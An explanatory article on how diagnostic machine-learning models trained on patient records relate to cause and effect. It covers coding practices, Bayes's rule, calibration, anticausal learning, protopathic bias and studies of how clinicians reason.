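# Medical diagnosis by machine learning and the direction of cause and effect

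## What does a diagnostic model learn from patient records?

Medical diagnosis means finding which disease explains a patient's complaints. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to give part of that work to computers, and most current attempts rely on machine learning. To build a diagnostic model, developers supply a program with many past patients' records and diagnoses instead of writing rules by hand. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the supplied diagnoses. The resulting model uses what staff have entered about a new patient to calculate the probability that the patient has a particular disease.

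Diseases cause symptoms, so a diagnostic model infers a likely cause from its effects. This is not a problem in itself, since a doctor does the same when inferring infection from a fever. But the model learns only which entries in patient records occur together, not why. Fever is associated with infection because infection causes fever, while an order for a blood culture is associated with infection because a doctor already suspected one. Both are columns in the training data, with nothing to mark this difference. Whether that does any harm depends on how people interpret the output and where they use the model, so it helps to know what the columns contain and who filled them in.

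### What is in a patient record

A patient record is the stored data on one person's care. MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database, is a fair example of what these records contain. According to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the database covers about 300,000 people who received care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. It includes free text, such as discharge summaries and radiology reports, and tables of laboratory results, vital signs, medications, procedures and coded diagnoses.

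Different people add to a patient's record at different times. A nurse may enter a temperature within minutes of arrival, a laboratory value appears only after someone has ordered the test, and the discharge summary comes when the patient leaves. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* that hospitals collect data mainly to support care, and that they use the same records for billing. The gaps in the records are therefore rarely random. For example, doctors usually measure troponin-T, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, only when they think a heart attack is probable, so the presence of a result is itself evidence of what a doctor thought.

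Developers often use diagnosis codes as the answers in training. A code is an entry from a fixed catalogue, usually some version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In American hospitals, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, a certified coder reads the record after the stay ends and assigns the codes. An algorithm then sorts them into a payment group, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has paid for hospital stays on that basis since 1983. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that codes can change during a stay and become final only after discharge. A model that takes them as inputs may therefore depend on information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made, a problem called label leakage.

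Under the official American rules, the CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), a code is based on the provider's statement that the condition exists, whatever clinical criteria the provider applied. The coder does not check whether the patient really had the disease. How an uncertain diagnosis is coded depends on the setting. If a hospital inpatient goes home with a diagnosis of "probable" or "suspected" pneumonia, the coder enters pneumonia as if it were established. If an outpatient's doctor writes the same words, the coder must enter the symptoms instead. Where the catalogue joins two conditions by the word "with", coders generally presume that one is due to the other, even if no doctor has linked them.

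In emergency departments, clinicians often choose the diagnostic code themselves, in the middle of a shift. Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, had two reviewers check 300 visits to the four public emergency departments of Tasmania, where any clinician can assign a code to any patient. The reviewers gave the same rating to 208 codes, of which 66.8% were correct, 15.9% were acceptable but too general to be of much use for audit or research, and 4.3% were clearly wrong. The share of correct codes ranged from 57% at one hospital to 89% at another. These figures may overstate accuracy somewhat because they leave out the 92 visits on which the reviewers disagreed, presumably the harder ones. Still, plain error seems to be a smaller problem than vagueness and local habit. A model trained on such codes learns to predict what staff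 will enter, which is close to, but not the same as, what patients have.

### How training works

Developers start with a table that has one row per patient or hospital stay. Most columns are inputs, and one holds the label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as a recorded diagnosis. The developers then choose a type of function with adjustable numbers to serve as the model, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible.

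The running example is an invented hospital with records on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease. Fever occurs in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No fever | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With fever as the only input, the best a model can do is count along the rows. Of the 260 patients with a fever, 80 have the disease, so P(disease | fever) = 80/260 = 31%, where the vertical bar means "given". Of the 740 without a fever, 20 have it, so P(disease | no fever) = 20/740 = 2.7%. Each of these figures is a posterior probability, the probability of a disease given the findings. Before anyone takes a temperature, the probability is 100/1,000 = 10%.

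Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, would store the same result as a baseline of −3.58 and a weight of 2.77 to add if the patient has a fever. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum s into a probability, so −3.58 becomes 2.7% for a patient without a fever and −0.81 becomes 31% for a patient with one. The model learns only the baseline and the weight, which would be the same whether the disease caused the fever, the fever caused the disease, or some third thing caused both. Real models have hundreds of inputs, and neural networks can have many millions of weights, but the fitting follows the same principle.

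A function with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the labels of its training cases and still do badly on new patients. Developers therefore keep some patients back as a test set and measure performance on them. For example, Ramadan and colleagues split 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV by date, using 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They also removed from the two smaller sets anyone who had an admission in the training set, so that no model was evaluated on a patient it had been trained on.

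### Two routes to the same probability

Counting along the rows estimates P(disease | findings) directly. It is also possible to start from the columns, with how often the finding occurs in people who have the disease. In the invented hospital P(fever | disease) is 80/100, or 80%, and P(fever | no disease) is 180/900, or 20%. What connects these to the posterior probability is the product rule, which Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, presents as one of the basic rules of probability: the chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, times the chance of the other given the one. Disease and fever can go into this rule in either order, so

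P(disease | fever) × P(fever) = P(fever | disease) × P(disease).

Dividing both sides by P(fever) gives Bayes's rule:

P(disease | fever) = P(fever | disease) × P(disease) / P(fever) = 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.31.

The 0.26 is the share of all patients who have a fever, 0.80 × 0.10 from those with the disease plus 0.20 × 0.90 from those without.

The two routes always agree when there is a single finding, but they can disagree when there are many, because nobody has enough patients to count every combination. Twenty yes-or-no findings make more than a million combinations, most of which will never appear in a hospital's records. Models that use Bayes's rule often avoid this problem with what Heckerman calls the naive Bayes assumption, that all symptoms are independent of one another given the true disease. This lets them multiply the probabilities for the separate findings.

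A naive Bayes model can be badly wrong when two symptoms carry the same information. Suppose everyone with a fever in the invented hospital also has chills, and nobody else does. Chills then add no information, and the right answer for a patient with both is still 31%. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. Fever is four times as common with the disease as without it, which brings the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. A naive Bayes model multiplies by four again for the chills and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. Logistic regression would split one weight between the two columns and stay at 31%.

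Using Bayes's rule has advantages, though. It separates how common a disease is from the symptoms it produces, and numbers like P(fever | disease) can come from a textbook or an experienced doctor, without a table of records.

### From written knowledge to fitted models

Early systems relied on that kind of knowledge. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted suggested using Bayes's rule for computer diagnosis in 1959. In the early 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began INTERNIST-1, a system for all of internal medicine, at the University of Pittsburgh. Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010) that a first version searched through networks of causes, and that the team dropped it after a year because it was so slow. Its replacement stored two numbers for each finding in a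 disease: how often the disease shows the finding, and how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis has a 4 out of 5 for frequency and a 0 for suggestion, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do too many people without it. The knowledge base, which passed to a successor called Quick Medical Reference (QMR), took about 50 person-years of work. Pathfinder, a system from the 1980s that Heckerman describes in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), helped pathologists distinguish more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. Its designers had to get every variable, connection and probability from an expert, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) explains. Fitting a model to records replaces most of that work with computation, but it leaves no expert who can explain why each number is there.

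### Measuring how well a model does

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. The fever model ranks a pair correctly when the patient with the disease has a fever and the other patient has none, which happens in 80 × 720 = 57,600 pairs. Another 28,800 pairs are ties, since both patients have a fever or neither does, and half of these is 14,400. The AUROC is therefore (57,600 + 14,400)/90,000 = 0.80.

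AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can have a good AUROC and still give wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The fever model is perfectly calibrated on its own 1,000 patients. Among those with a prediction of 31%, 31% have the disease. Doubling its outputs to 62% and 5.4% would leave the AUROC at 0.80, but a doctor who believed the 62% would treat many people for a disease they do not have.

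Good results at the hospital that supplied the training data are weak evidence that a model will work at another hospital, where the patients and the staff's habits may differ. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital, region or period not used to build it. For example, the fever model could be run, unchanged, on next year's patients at a clinic in another city. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list independent external validation as one of the requirements for using diagnostic AI in practice.

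### Confounders and arrows

A model can pass all of these tests even if none of its inputs has a causal link to the disease. A confounder is a factor that influences two others, so that they occur together even though neither causes the other. Age, for example, is a confounder of grey hair and cataracts. A model that predicts cataracts from grey hair will be right fairly often, but changing a person's hair colour would not change their risk of cataracts.

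In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. An arrow from disease to fever means that causing the disease would make a fever more likely. If no arrow runs from fever to disease, lowering the fever with paracetamol does not affect the disease. In a Bayesian network, the type of model behind Pathfinder, the arrows show only statistical dependence between variables, not cause and effect. Heckerman shows with a small example about credit-card fraud that these arrows can change with the order in which the builder considers the variables. A Bayesian network of the invented hospital could have an arrow from fever to disease and, with the probabilities 26%, 31% and 2.7%, still reproduce every number in the table.

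## How can training on records turn cause and effect around?

A diagnostic model can seem to reverse cause and effect for several reasons, not all of which are errors. It infers diseases from symptoms, as any doctor must, although the disease causes the symptoms. It learns from tables that do not show what causes what, so a reader can mistake the weight on a symptom for the symptom's influence on the disease. Staff also often respond to a disease before anyone has diagnosed it, so their response can appear in the record before the diagnosis and look like a cause of the disease.

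### Predicting a cause from its effects

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) divides prediction tasks by the direction of causation. In causal prediction, the inputs are causes and the output is their effect, as when a model predicts blood sugar from a dose of insulin. In anticausal prediction, the inputs are effects and the output is their cause. The paper's example is a program that reads handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, the intention produces the image, and the program infers the intention from the image. Inferring an infection from a fever has the same structure.

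The direction matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, P(effect | cause) is a mechanism that carries no information about how common the cause is. There is then no reason to expect one to change when the other does. In the invented hospital, the mechanism is that fever occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. If the disease became twice as common, both figures should stay the same, but P(disease | fever) would rise from 31% to 50%. A model that fits P(disease | fever) directly therefore combines the mechanism with the local frequency of the disease, so the researchers think it generally better to model P(fever | disease) first and then apply Bayes's rule.

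The same asymmetry appears with numerical measurements. Suppose the severity of a disease among a hospital's patients is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a blood test gives the severity plus a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1. Predicting the reading from the severity is simple because the average reading always equals the severity. Predicting the severity from the reading is harder. A reading of 5 means an average severity of 5, but a reading of 10.5 can come only from severities between 9.5 and 10, which average 9.75. The prediction also depends on the mix of patients. A reading of 5.5 means an average severity of 5.5 at this hospital, but 4.75 at a clinic where severity is spread evenly between 0 and 5, even though the test works the same way in both places.

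If the assumption holds, the many hospital records without a reliable label should help a model when its inputs are effects of the disease, because patients with and without the disease will tend to form separate clusters. If the inputs are causes, these extra records should be useless. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by sorting data sets from earlier studies by causal direction and comparing results with and without unlabelled data. In tasks with a numerical output, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets whose inputs were effects (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the nine whose inputs were causes (p = 0.65). With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the smallest value their test can give, so the result is as clear as such a small sample allows. But the researchers assigned the directions by their own judgement, and they call the analysis preliminary.

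Whether a medical task is anticausal depends on the label as much as on the disease. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, compare two labels for magnified photographs of skin lesions. If the label is a biopsy result, it stands in for the cancer itself, which causes the lesion's appearance, so predicting the label from the photograph is anticausal. If the label is a doctor's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" after looking at the lesion, the appearance causes the label and the task is causal. To tell the two cases apart, they ask whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label.

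By the same test, fever is both an effect of the disease and one of the causes of the diagnosis code used as its label. The code is based on the provider's statement, and the provider has usually seen the temperature chart. Changing the chart might therefore have changed the code, but it would not have changed the infection.

### Running a mechanism backwards

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine learning tasks are anticausal, and that fitting a model to labels amounts to inverting a causal mechanism directly. A simple mechanism can have an inverse that is hard to compute. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is much harder. Other inverses are unstable, so a small error in measuring the effect leads to a very different inferred cause.

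An anticausal model can still do well on new cases from the same source as its training data, because it only has to fill in the gaps between the cases it was trained on. Kilbertus and colleagues call this weak generalization. They expect trouble with strong generalization, which means working in situations unlike the training data, because a fitted inverse may not carry over to those situations the way a mechanism should.

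Their remedy is to search for the cause. A program proposes one, runs a causal model forwards to predict its effects, compares them with the observation, and tries again until the two match. An ordinary anticausal model can suggest which causes to try first. To recognise a cat in a photograph, for example, a program could draw three-dimensional models of many objects from every angle until one reproduced the picture. Similarly, to diagnose a patient, a program could work out what each candidate disease would do to the patient and reject those that would not produce the findings.

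The proof that such a search finds a valid cause requires a known, deterministic causal model and a finite list of possible causes, conditions that medicine rarely meets. In the invented hospital, the disease produces a fever in only 80% of patients, and 180 people without the disease have a fever. If two diseases fit the findings equally well, the search returns whichever it reaches first. Bayesian inference, which Kilbertus and colleagues regard as a form of the same search, handles these cases better because it weighs each cause by how common it is and how often it produces the findings.

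The paper's evidence comes from other researchers' experiments, in fields such as image recognition and astronomy. It also acknowledges that anticausal learning often works well. Some inverses are easy, and inferring a label such as "7" is far easier than fully describing the writer's brain. Many diagnoses are coarse labels of this kind, which may be why simple models of symptoms work as well as they do.

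### One table, two directions

The fever table fits either direction of causation. If the disease causes fever, it is natural to build the table by multiplying the share of people who have the disease by the share of those people who have a fever, P(disease) × P(fever | disease). If fever causes the disease, it is natural to use P(fever) × P(disease | fever) instead.

| | If disease causes fever | If fever causes disease | Patients per 1,000 |
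|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and fever | 100/1,000 × 80/100 | 260/1,000 × 80/260 | 80 |
| Disease, no fever | 100/1,000 × 20/100 | 740/1,000 × 20/740 | 20 |
| Fever, no disease | 900/1,000 × 180/900 | 260/1,000 × 180/260 | 180 |
| Neither | 900/1,000 × 720/900 | 740/1,000 × 720/740 | 720 |

Statisticians describe these as two factorisations of the same joint distribution. They agree in every row, so comparing them with the records can't favour one over the other. Records from a million more patients would make the four numbers more precise but still wouldn't help choose between the factorisations.

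The weight in a logistic regression doesn't indicate the direction of cause and effect either. The fever model's weight of 2.77 is the natural logarithm of 16, because the odds of disease are 16 times as high with a fever as without one. A model that predicts fever from disease has a different baseline, −1.39, but the same weight, because the odds of fever are also 16 times as high with the disease as without it.

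### What happens when a drug removes the fever

The direction of cause and effect matters once someone intervenes. Suppose the invented hospital gives all 1,000 patients a drug that removes fever and does nothing else.

If fever caused the disease, and no confounder linked them, every patient would now have the 2.7% risk of a person without a fever, which gives 1,000 × 20/740 = 27 cases. If the disease causes fever, the drug reduces P(fever | disease) from 80% to zero but doesn't change P(disease), so all 100 patients still have the disease. Researchers use the word "do" to distinguish observing that a patient has no fever from removing the fever. P(disease | no fever) is 2.7%, the frequency among people who happen to have no fever, while P(disease | do(no fever)) is 10%, the frequency after everyone's fever is removed.

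Behnam and Wang (2025) state in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* that in anticausal tasks, changing the label changes the features, but not the other way around. Curing the disease in the invented hospital would therefore reduce the number of people with a fever from 260 to 200.

Anyone who read the fever model causally would expect the drug to prevent 73 cases, but it would prevent none. The mistake is in the causal reading, because the 2.7% correctly described people whose temperature nobody had altered. The drug can also make the model's predictions wrong for someone who reads them correctly. If nurses give the drug before they take temperatures, the model assigns 2.7% to every patient and predicts 27 cases in a group that has 100. Its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.5 because all patients get the same score.

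Doctors have run a rough counterpart of this experiment. *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection* (2015) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 intensive care patients with a fever and a known or suspected infection to receive paracetamol or a placebo. By day 90, 15.9% of the paracetamol group and 16.6% of the placebo group had died, and the drug did not affect the number of days patients spent alive and out of intensive care. This would be expected if fever is mostly a sign of the infection and not what makes it dangerous. The evidence is weak, though, because the trial did not measure whether the infection was still there. The two groups' temperatures also differed by only about 0.5°C, as the review *Therapeutic hyperthermia for the treatment of infection* notes. The review adds that a 2021 meta-analysis of 13 trials reported similar results.

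### When the response comes first in the record

The dates in a patient record can put an effect before its cause, because a diagnosis is dated to the day someone made or entered it, not the day the disease began. A tumour may cause heartburn for months before a biopsy reveals the cancer. If a doctor prescribes a drug for the heartburn in the meantime, the drug appears in the record before the cancer does.

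*Reverse causation bias* explains that a drug appears to cause a disease when doctors prescribe it for symptoms of the disease before they have correctly diagnosed it. Drug safety researchers call this error protopathic bias, or reverse causation bias.

Proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, are a documented case. Several observational studies had linked long-term use to stomach cancer. *Association between proton pump inhibitor use and upper gastrointestinal cancer* (Sawaid, Din and colleagues, 2026) compared 875 members of an Israeli health organisation who had developed cancer of the oesophagus, stomach or duodenum with 8,750 similar members who had not. The drugs at first looked dangerous, because people who had bought one of them, esomeprazole, in the previous five years had four times the odds of cancer.

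The researchers then separated the purchases by date. For esomeprazole bought in roughly the last five weeks before the diagnosis, the odds ratio was 7.70. For earlier purchases within six months of the diagnosis, it was 5.80, and for those more than a year before, there was no significant association. If a drug slowly caused cancer, use several years earlier should still be associated with it. When the researchers left out the final year before the diagnosis and adjusted for recorded stomach complaints, none of the drugs was associated with higher odds. Use of omeprazole, another of these drugs, 3 to 10 years before the diagnosis was associated with lower odds (0.62). The drug may protect the stomach, or some bias may remain.

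Confounding and protopathic bias need different corrections. A stomach ulcer can lead to a prescription and may also raise the risk of cancer, so it is a confounder, and researchers can adjust for it. In protopathic bias, the undiagnosed cancer leads to the prescription. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* concludes that adjustment is useless in that case because the bias is not a form of confounding. Leaving out the period in which the disease may already have been causing symptoms can help. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* recommends this for studies of painkillers, which men often take for pain from metastases before their cancer is diagnosed.

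A diagnostic model trained on the Israeli records would probably give a recent purchase of esomeprazole a large positive weight. The purchase is evidence of an undiagnosed tumour, but stopping the drug would not remove it. Test orders can likewise appear in a record before the diagnosis.

### What can reveal the direction

Random assignment is the most direct way to find out the direction of cause and effect. In the paracetamol trial, researchers chose at random who received the drug, so the patients' illness could not have influenced the choice. But researchers cannot randomly give people a disease, and nobody will run a trial for each of the hundreds of inputs in a model.

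Timing helps distinguish cause from effect if the dates refer to events in the body, or if researchers know how long a disease can stay hidden. Sawaid and colleagues could compare early and late purchases only because their pharmacy records went back ten years. Even perfect dates can only rule out that a later event caused an earlier one, not that a confounder caused both.

The answer often comes from knowledge that is not in the table. Physiologists know how an infection raises body temperature, and counting patients would add little to that. Castro and colleagues think that working out the causal structure generally requires background information on how people collected the data. For instance, a radiologist may have relied partly on blood tests when writing a report, so a label taken from that report may not be an effect of the image alone.

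With enough outside knowledge, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a treatment from records. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, used MIMIC-IV to study albumin, a blood protein that doctors sometimes add to intravenous fluids for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In randomised trials, albumin had made no difference to deaths on average. Of the 18,121 patients they analysed, 3,559 had received albumin in their first day of intensive care. As the researchers adjusted for more of the confounders that experts had identified, their estimate moved closer to the trial result. They had to assume that no important confounder was missing, and they already knew from the trials what answer to expect.

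Other methods try to infer the direction of cause and effect from the data, with the help of extra assumptions. With three or more variables, some patterns of association fit only some causal directions. Suppose influenza and kidney infections are unrelated in the population. Among people with a fever they will still be associated, because those without influenza must have the fever for some other reason, such as a kidney infection. If no hidden factor interferes, one would expect this pattern if both diseases cause fever, but not if fever causes both diseases. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, such tests usually leave several possible causal graphs. With only two variables, there is no such pattern to test.

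For two numerical variables, researchers can use an additive noise model, which assumes that the effect equals some function of the cause plus a random error unrelated to the cause. The blood test described earlier meets this assumption, since its error lies between −1 and 1 at every severity. The assumption fails in the opposite direction, because the true severity may be up to 1 away from its average when the reading is 5, but only 0.25 away when the reading is 10.5. The model therefore fits only with severity as the cause and the reading as the effect.

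An additive noise model can fit in at most one direction, apart from certain exceptions such as a straight-line relationship with normally distributed errors. But it cannot find the direction if there is a confounder or if the error is not additive. The result also concerns numerical variables, so it doesn't help with a yes-or-no table like the one for fever.

### Does a predictor need a causal direction?

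Up to a point, a diagnostic model only has to predict, and prediction doesn't require the direction of cause and effect. Even grey hair helps to predict cataracts, though it doesn't cause them.

Prescription records could help a model detect pancreatic cancer earlier. Morel, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Prediagnostic prescription patterns in pancreatic cancer*, studied 12,990 patients in England. Insulin prescribing rose above its earlier trend 19 months before diagnosis, and prescribing of reflux drugs and opioids did so 7 months before. The researchers suggest that the early rise in insulin prescribing reflects diabetes caused by the tumour. A model could use a new insulin prescription as a warning sign, and it would work equally well if its developers wrongly believed that insulin causes the cancer. However, only 1.9% of the patients received their first insulin prescription in the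 year before diagnosis, and because every patient in the study had cancer, it cannot show how often such a prescription would be a false alarm.

The objection holds if new records are produced in the same way as the training records, if every input exists at the time of the prediction, and if people use the output only to estimate who has the disease. It fails when someone uses the model to decide what to change. Doutreligne and colleagues found that information from after the start of treatment markedly improved predictions of death in intensive care. That information is of no use to a doctor who still has to choose the treatment, because the choice depends on what would happen to the patient with and without the treatment. A low predicted risk may also be the result of good care. In models of death from pneumonia, for example, patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk because of the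 care they received.

Even a developer who wants only predictions may need to know the direction of cause and effect when a model moves to another hospital, where the disease may be more common or appear differently in the data. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe an invented sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The developers give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but this barely helps, because the monitors there produce different readings for the same patient. The developers need to recalibrate the measurements, but they can discover this only by finding out how the readings were produced.

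## Do clinicians reason from the mechanisms of disease?

Experienced doctors know a great deal about how diseases produce symptoms, but in routine cases they mostly seem to recognise a disease without working through its mechanism. They turn to mechanisms mainly when a case is difficult. People often say that doctors understand causes while machines know only associations. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, describe existing algorithms as picking the diseases that correlate best with a patient's symptoms, and doctors as picking the diseases that best explain them. Psychologists have studied doctors' reasoning since the 1970s, and their experiments only partly support this description of doctors.

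### How doctors arrive at a diagnosis

In the early 1970s, Arthur Elstein's group at Michigan State University and another group at McMaster University in Canada watched doctors and students examine standardised patients, people who act out a case. Within minutes the participants had several possible diagnoses in mind, and they then looked for information to confirm or reject them. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. As Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning*, the method explained expertise poorly, because students used it too. Experts had better hypotheses than students, but they didn't have more of them or form them sooner. Success on one case also predicted success on the next only weakly, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, so knowledge of the particular disease seems to matter more than any general skill in reasoning.

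One view is that diagnostic hypotheses come from abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a cause that would explain it. Richens and colleagues take this view and define diagnosis as identifying the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms. Their definition mainly describes what a diagnosis should achieve. A doctor might find the explanation by thinking through physiology or by remembering what usually causes such symptoms.

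Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows proposed in 1984 that doctors store each disease as an illness script. *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin, 1988) describes the script's three parts: the conditions that make the disease more likely, the fault in the body, and the signs and symptoms that follow. For example, a doctor will think of gallstones sooner when an overweight woman of 55 has an attack of abdominal pain than when a thin young man does. The script has a causal structure, but a doctor can use the link between age, weight and gallstones without thinking about how gallstones form.

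Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks emphasise rapid recognition instead. They think a doctor often identifies a disease because the patient resembles an earlier one, usually without being aware of the comparison. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second, too little time to reason through a chain of causes. In another experiment, resemblance to an earlier case affected the diagnosis even when the two patients shared only an irrelevant feature, such as their occupation. Such a feature is similar to what machine learning researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

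Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen give mechanisms a larger role. They think students first learn detailed chains of cause and effect, and that experience packs these chains into broader clinical concepts, a process they call encapsulation. Students explained a case of infected heart valves step by step, from contaminated syringes to the symptoms, whereas experts used the single concept of sepsis. *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* reports a similar change in vocabulary. Students described heart failure as "fluid buildup", while more experienced participants spoke of "volume overload".

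These accounts are largely compatible. Pat Croskerry and others have applied dual-process theories to medicine, in which fast recognition suggests a diagnosis and slower, deliberate reasoning checks it. But the check is not always independent. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) warn that an early hypothesis can lead a doctor to reinterpret critical findings to fit it.

### A patient with too much potassium

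Mechanisms are most useful when several causes could produce the same finding. In *Does Applying Biomedical Knowledge Improve Diagnostic Performance When Solving Electrolyte Problems?* (2010), McLaughlin, Novak and colleagues gave medical students and kidney specialists the case of a 62-year-old woman with diabetes. She has been in hospital for 12 days with an infected foot ulcer, and takes an antibiotic for the infection and enalapril for high blood pressure. Five days ago she developed diarrhoea. Since then, her blood potassium has risen from 4.6 to 5.8 mmol/L, and her bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, has fallen to 12 mmol/L, about half the normal level.

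Potassium can rise because a patient takes in too much, the kidneys remove too little, or cells release it into the blood. Enalapril is an obvious possible cause. It lowers aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium, so many patients with high potassium are taking it or a similar drug. The diarrhoea is another possible cause, because it drains bicarbonate from the body and makes the blood more acidic. Cells then take up hydrogen ions from the blood and release potassium in exchange.

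The two explanations predict different results in the urine. If a lack of aldosterone were the cause, the kidneys would be excreting too little potassium. Doctors can check this with the transtubular potassium gradient, which compares potassium in the urine and the blood and corrects for how concentrated the urine is. The patient's value was 10.1. One specialist, thinking aloud, took this to mean that her kidney cells were responding normally to the high potassium. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was also low enough to suggest that her kidneys were still filtering adequately.

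The next step was to find out what kind of acidity she had. The anion gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, here 130 − 106 − 12 = 12, which is normal. Lactic acid and similar acids would widen the gap, but losing bicarbonate through diarrhoea does not, because chloride takes its place. The specialist correctly concluded that the acidity had displaced potassium from the cells.

A doctor who reasons this way need not have seen another diabetic patient with diarrhoea who takes enalapril. The effects of the drug and of the diarrhoea are known separately, and the doctor can combine them. A model fitted to records may have few such patients to learn from, or none. The doctor can also use mechanisms to rule out some causes altogether. One of the answers offered was an overproduction of aldosterone, but this makes the kidneys excrete more potassium, so it cannot explain a high level, however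 often the two might appear together in records. Knowing the mechanism also lets the doctor predict the effects of treatment, which the association between enalapril and high potassium, though real, would not. Correcting the acidity should send potassium back into the cells, while stopping enalapril would leave the acidity as it was.

### Routine and difficult cases

To find out whether doctors normally think like this, Boshuizen and colleagues gave participants a case of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, on 48 cards and asked them to think aloud as they read. In a first experiment with four people, a second-year student often mentioned basic science and an experienced family doctor hardly did. The doctor might have forgotten the science, remembered it but no longer connected it with patients, or absorbed it into the clinical concepts he or she used.

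In a second experiment, the researchers tested these possibilities by also asking the 20 participants to explain the disease process after making a diagnosis. Experts gave the most elaborate explanations, so they had not forgotten the science. The overlap between the concepts in these explanations and those used during diagnosis rose from 0.149 among novices to 0.562 among experts. The researchers concluded that experts' knowledge of mechanisms had merged with their illness scripts, and Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) defend the same view in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*. However, only five participants were experts, and all of them saw the same case. Shared concepts are also indirect evidence, since a doctor can use the word "sepsis" as a label without drawing on the physiology behind it.

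Clinicians' use of mechanisms is easier to see in harder cases. Norman describes a study of very difficult kidney cases in which expert nephrologists used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. McLaughlin and colleagues found a less clear pattern when they gave four cases, including the woman with high potassium, to 13 first-year students and 19 nephrologists. Both groups mentioned an average of 1.8 relevant biomedical concepts per case, but the nephrologists were right 86.8% of the time and the students 63.5%. Students who applied more of the concepts had much higher odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 4.66). For the nephrologists, the odds ratio was 1.72, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 3.11, so applying more concepts may not have helped them. They could probably rely on clinical experience, while the students had only physiology. Thinking aloud also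 misses reasoning that is too quick to put into words.

In these studies, people who knew more about mechanisms may have known more about everything. To avoid this problem, Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007), in *It all make sense*, taught beginners a set of artificial diseases and explained to only one group why each disease produced its features. A week later, that group diagnosed 89% of cases correctly and the other group 78%. In a companion paper, *The role of biomedical knowledge in diagnosis of difficult clinical cases* (2007), the group that knew the mechanisms also did better when the cases contained irrelevant findings or unfamiliar terms. Schmidt and Mamede suggest that a mechanism holds a disease's features together in memory. If so, knowing mechanisms could improve routine diagnoses even when a doctor never consciously thinks of them. However, the experiments involved beginners and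 invented diseases, and experienced doctors may have other ways to remember.

### Errors with probabilities

A doctor can know how a disease works without knowing how common it is. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in eight American states about four common situations. The practitioners overestimated the probability of disease in all four, even before any test. According to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, their typical estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram in a healthy 45-year-old woman with no risk factors was 50%, while the evidence supports a figure below 10%. For pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray, their typical estimate was 95%, while the evidence supports 65%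 at most.

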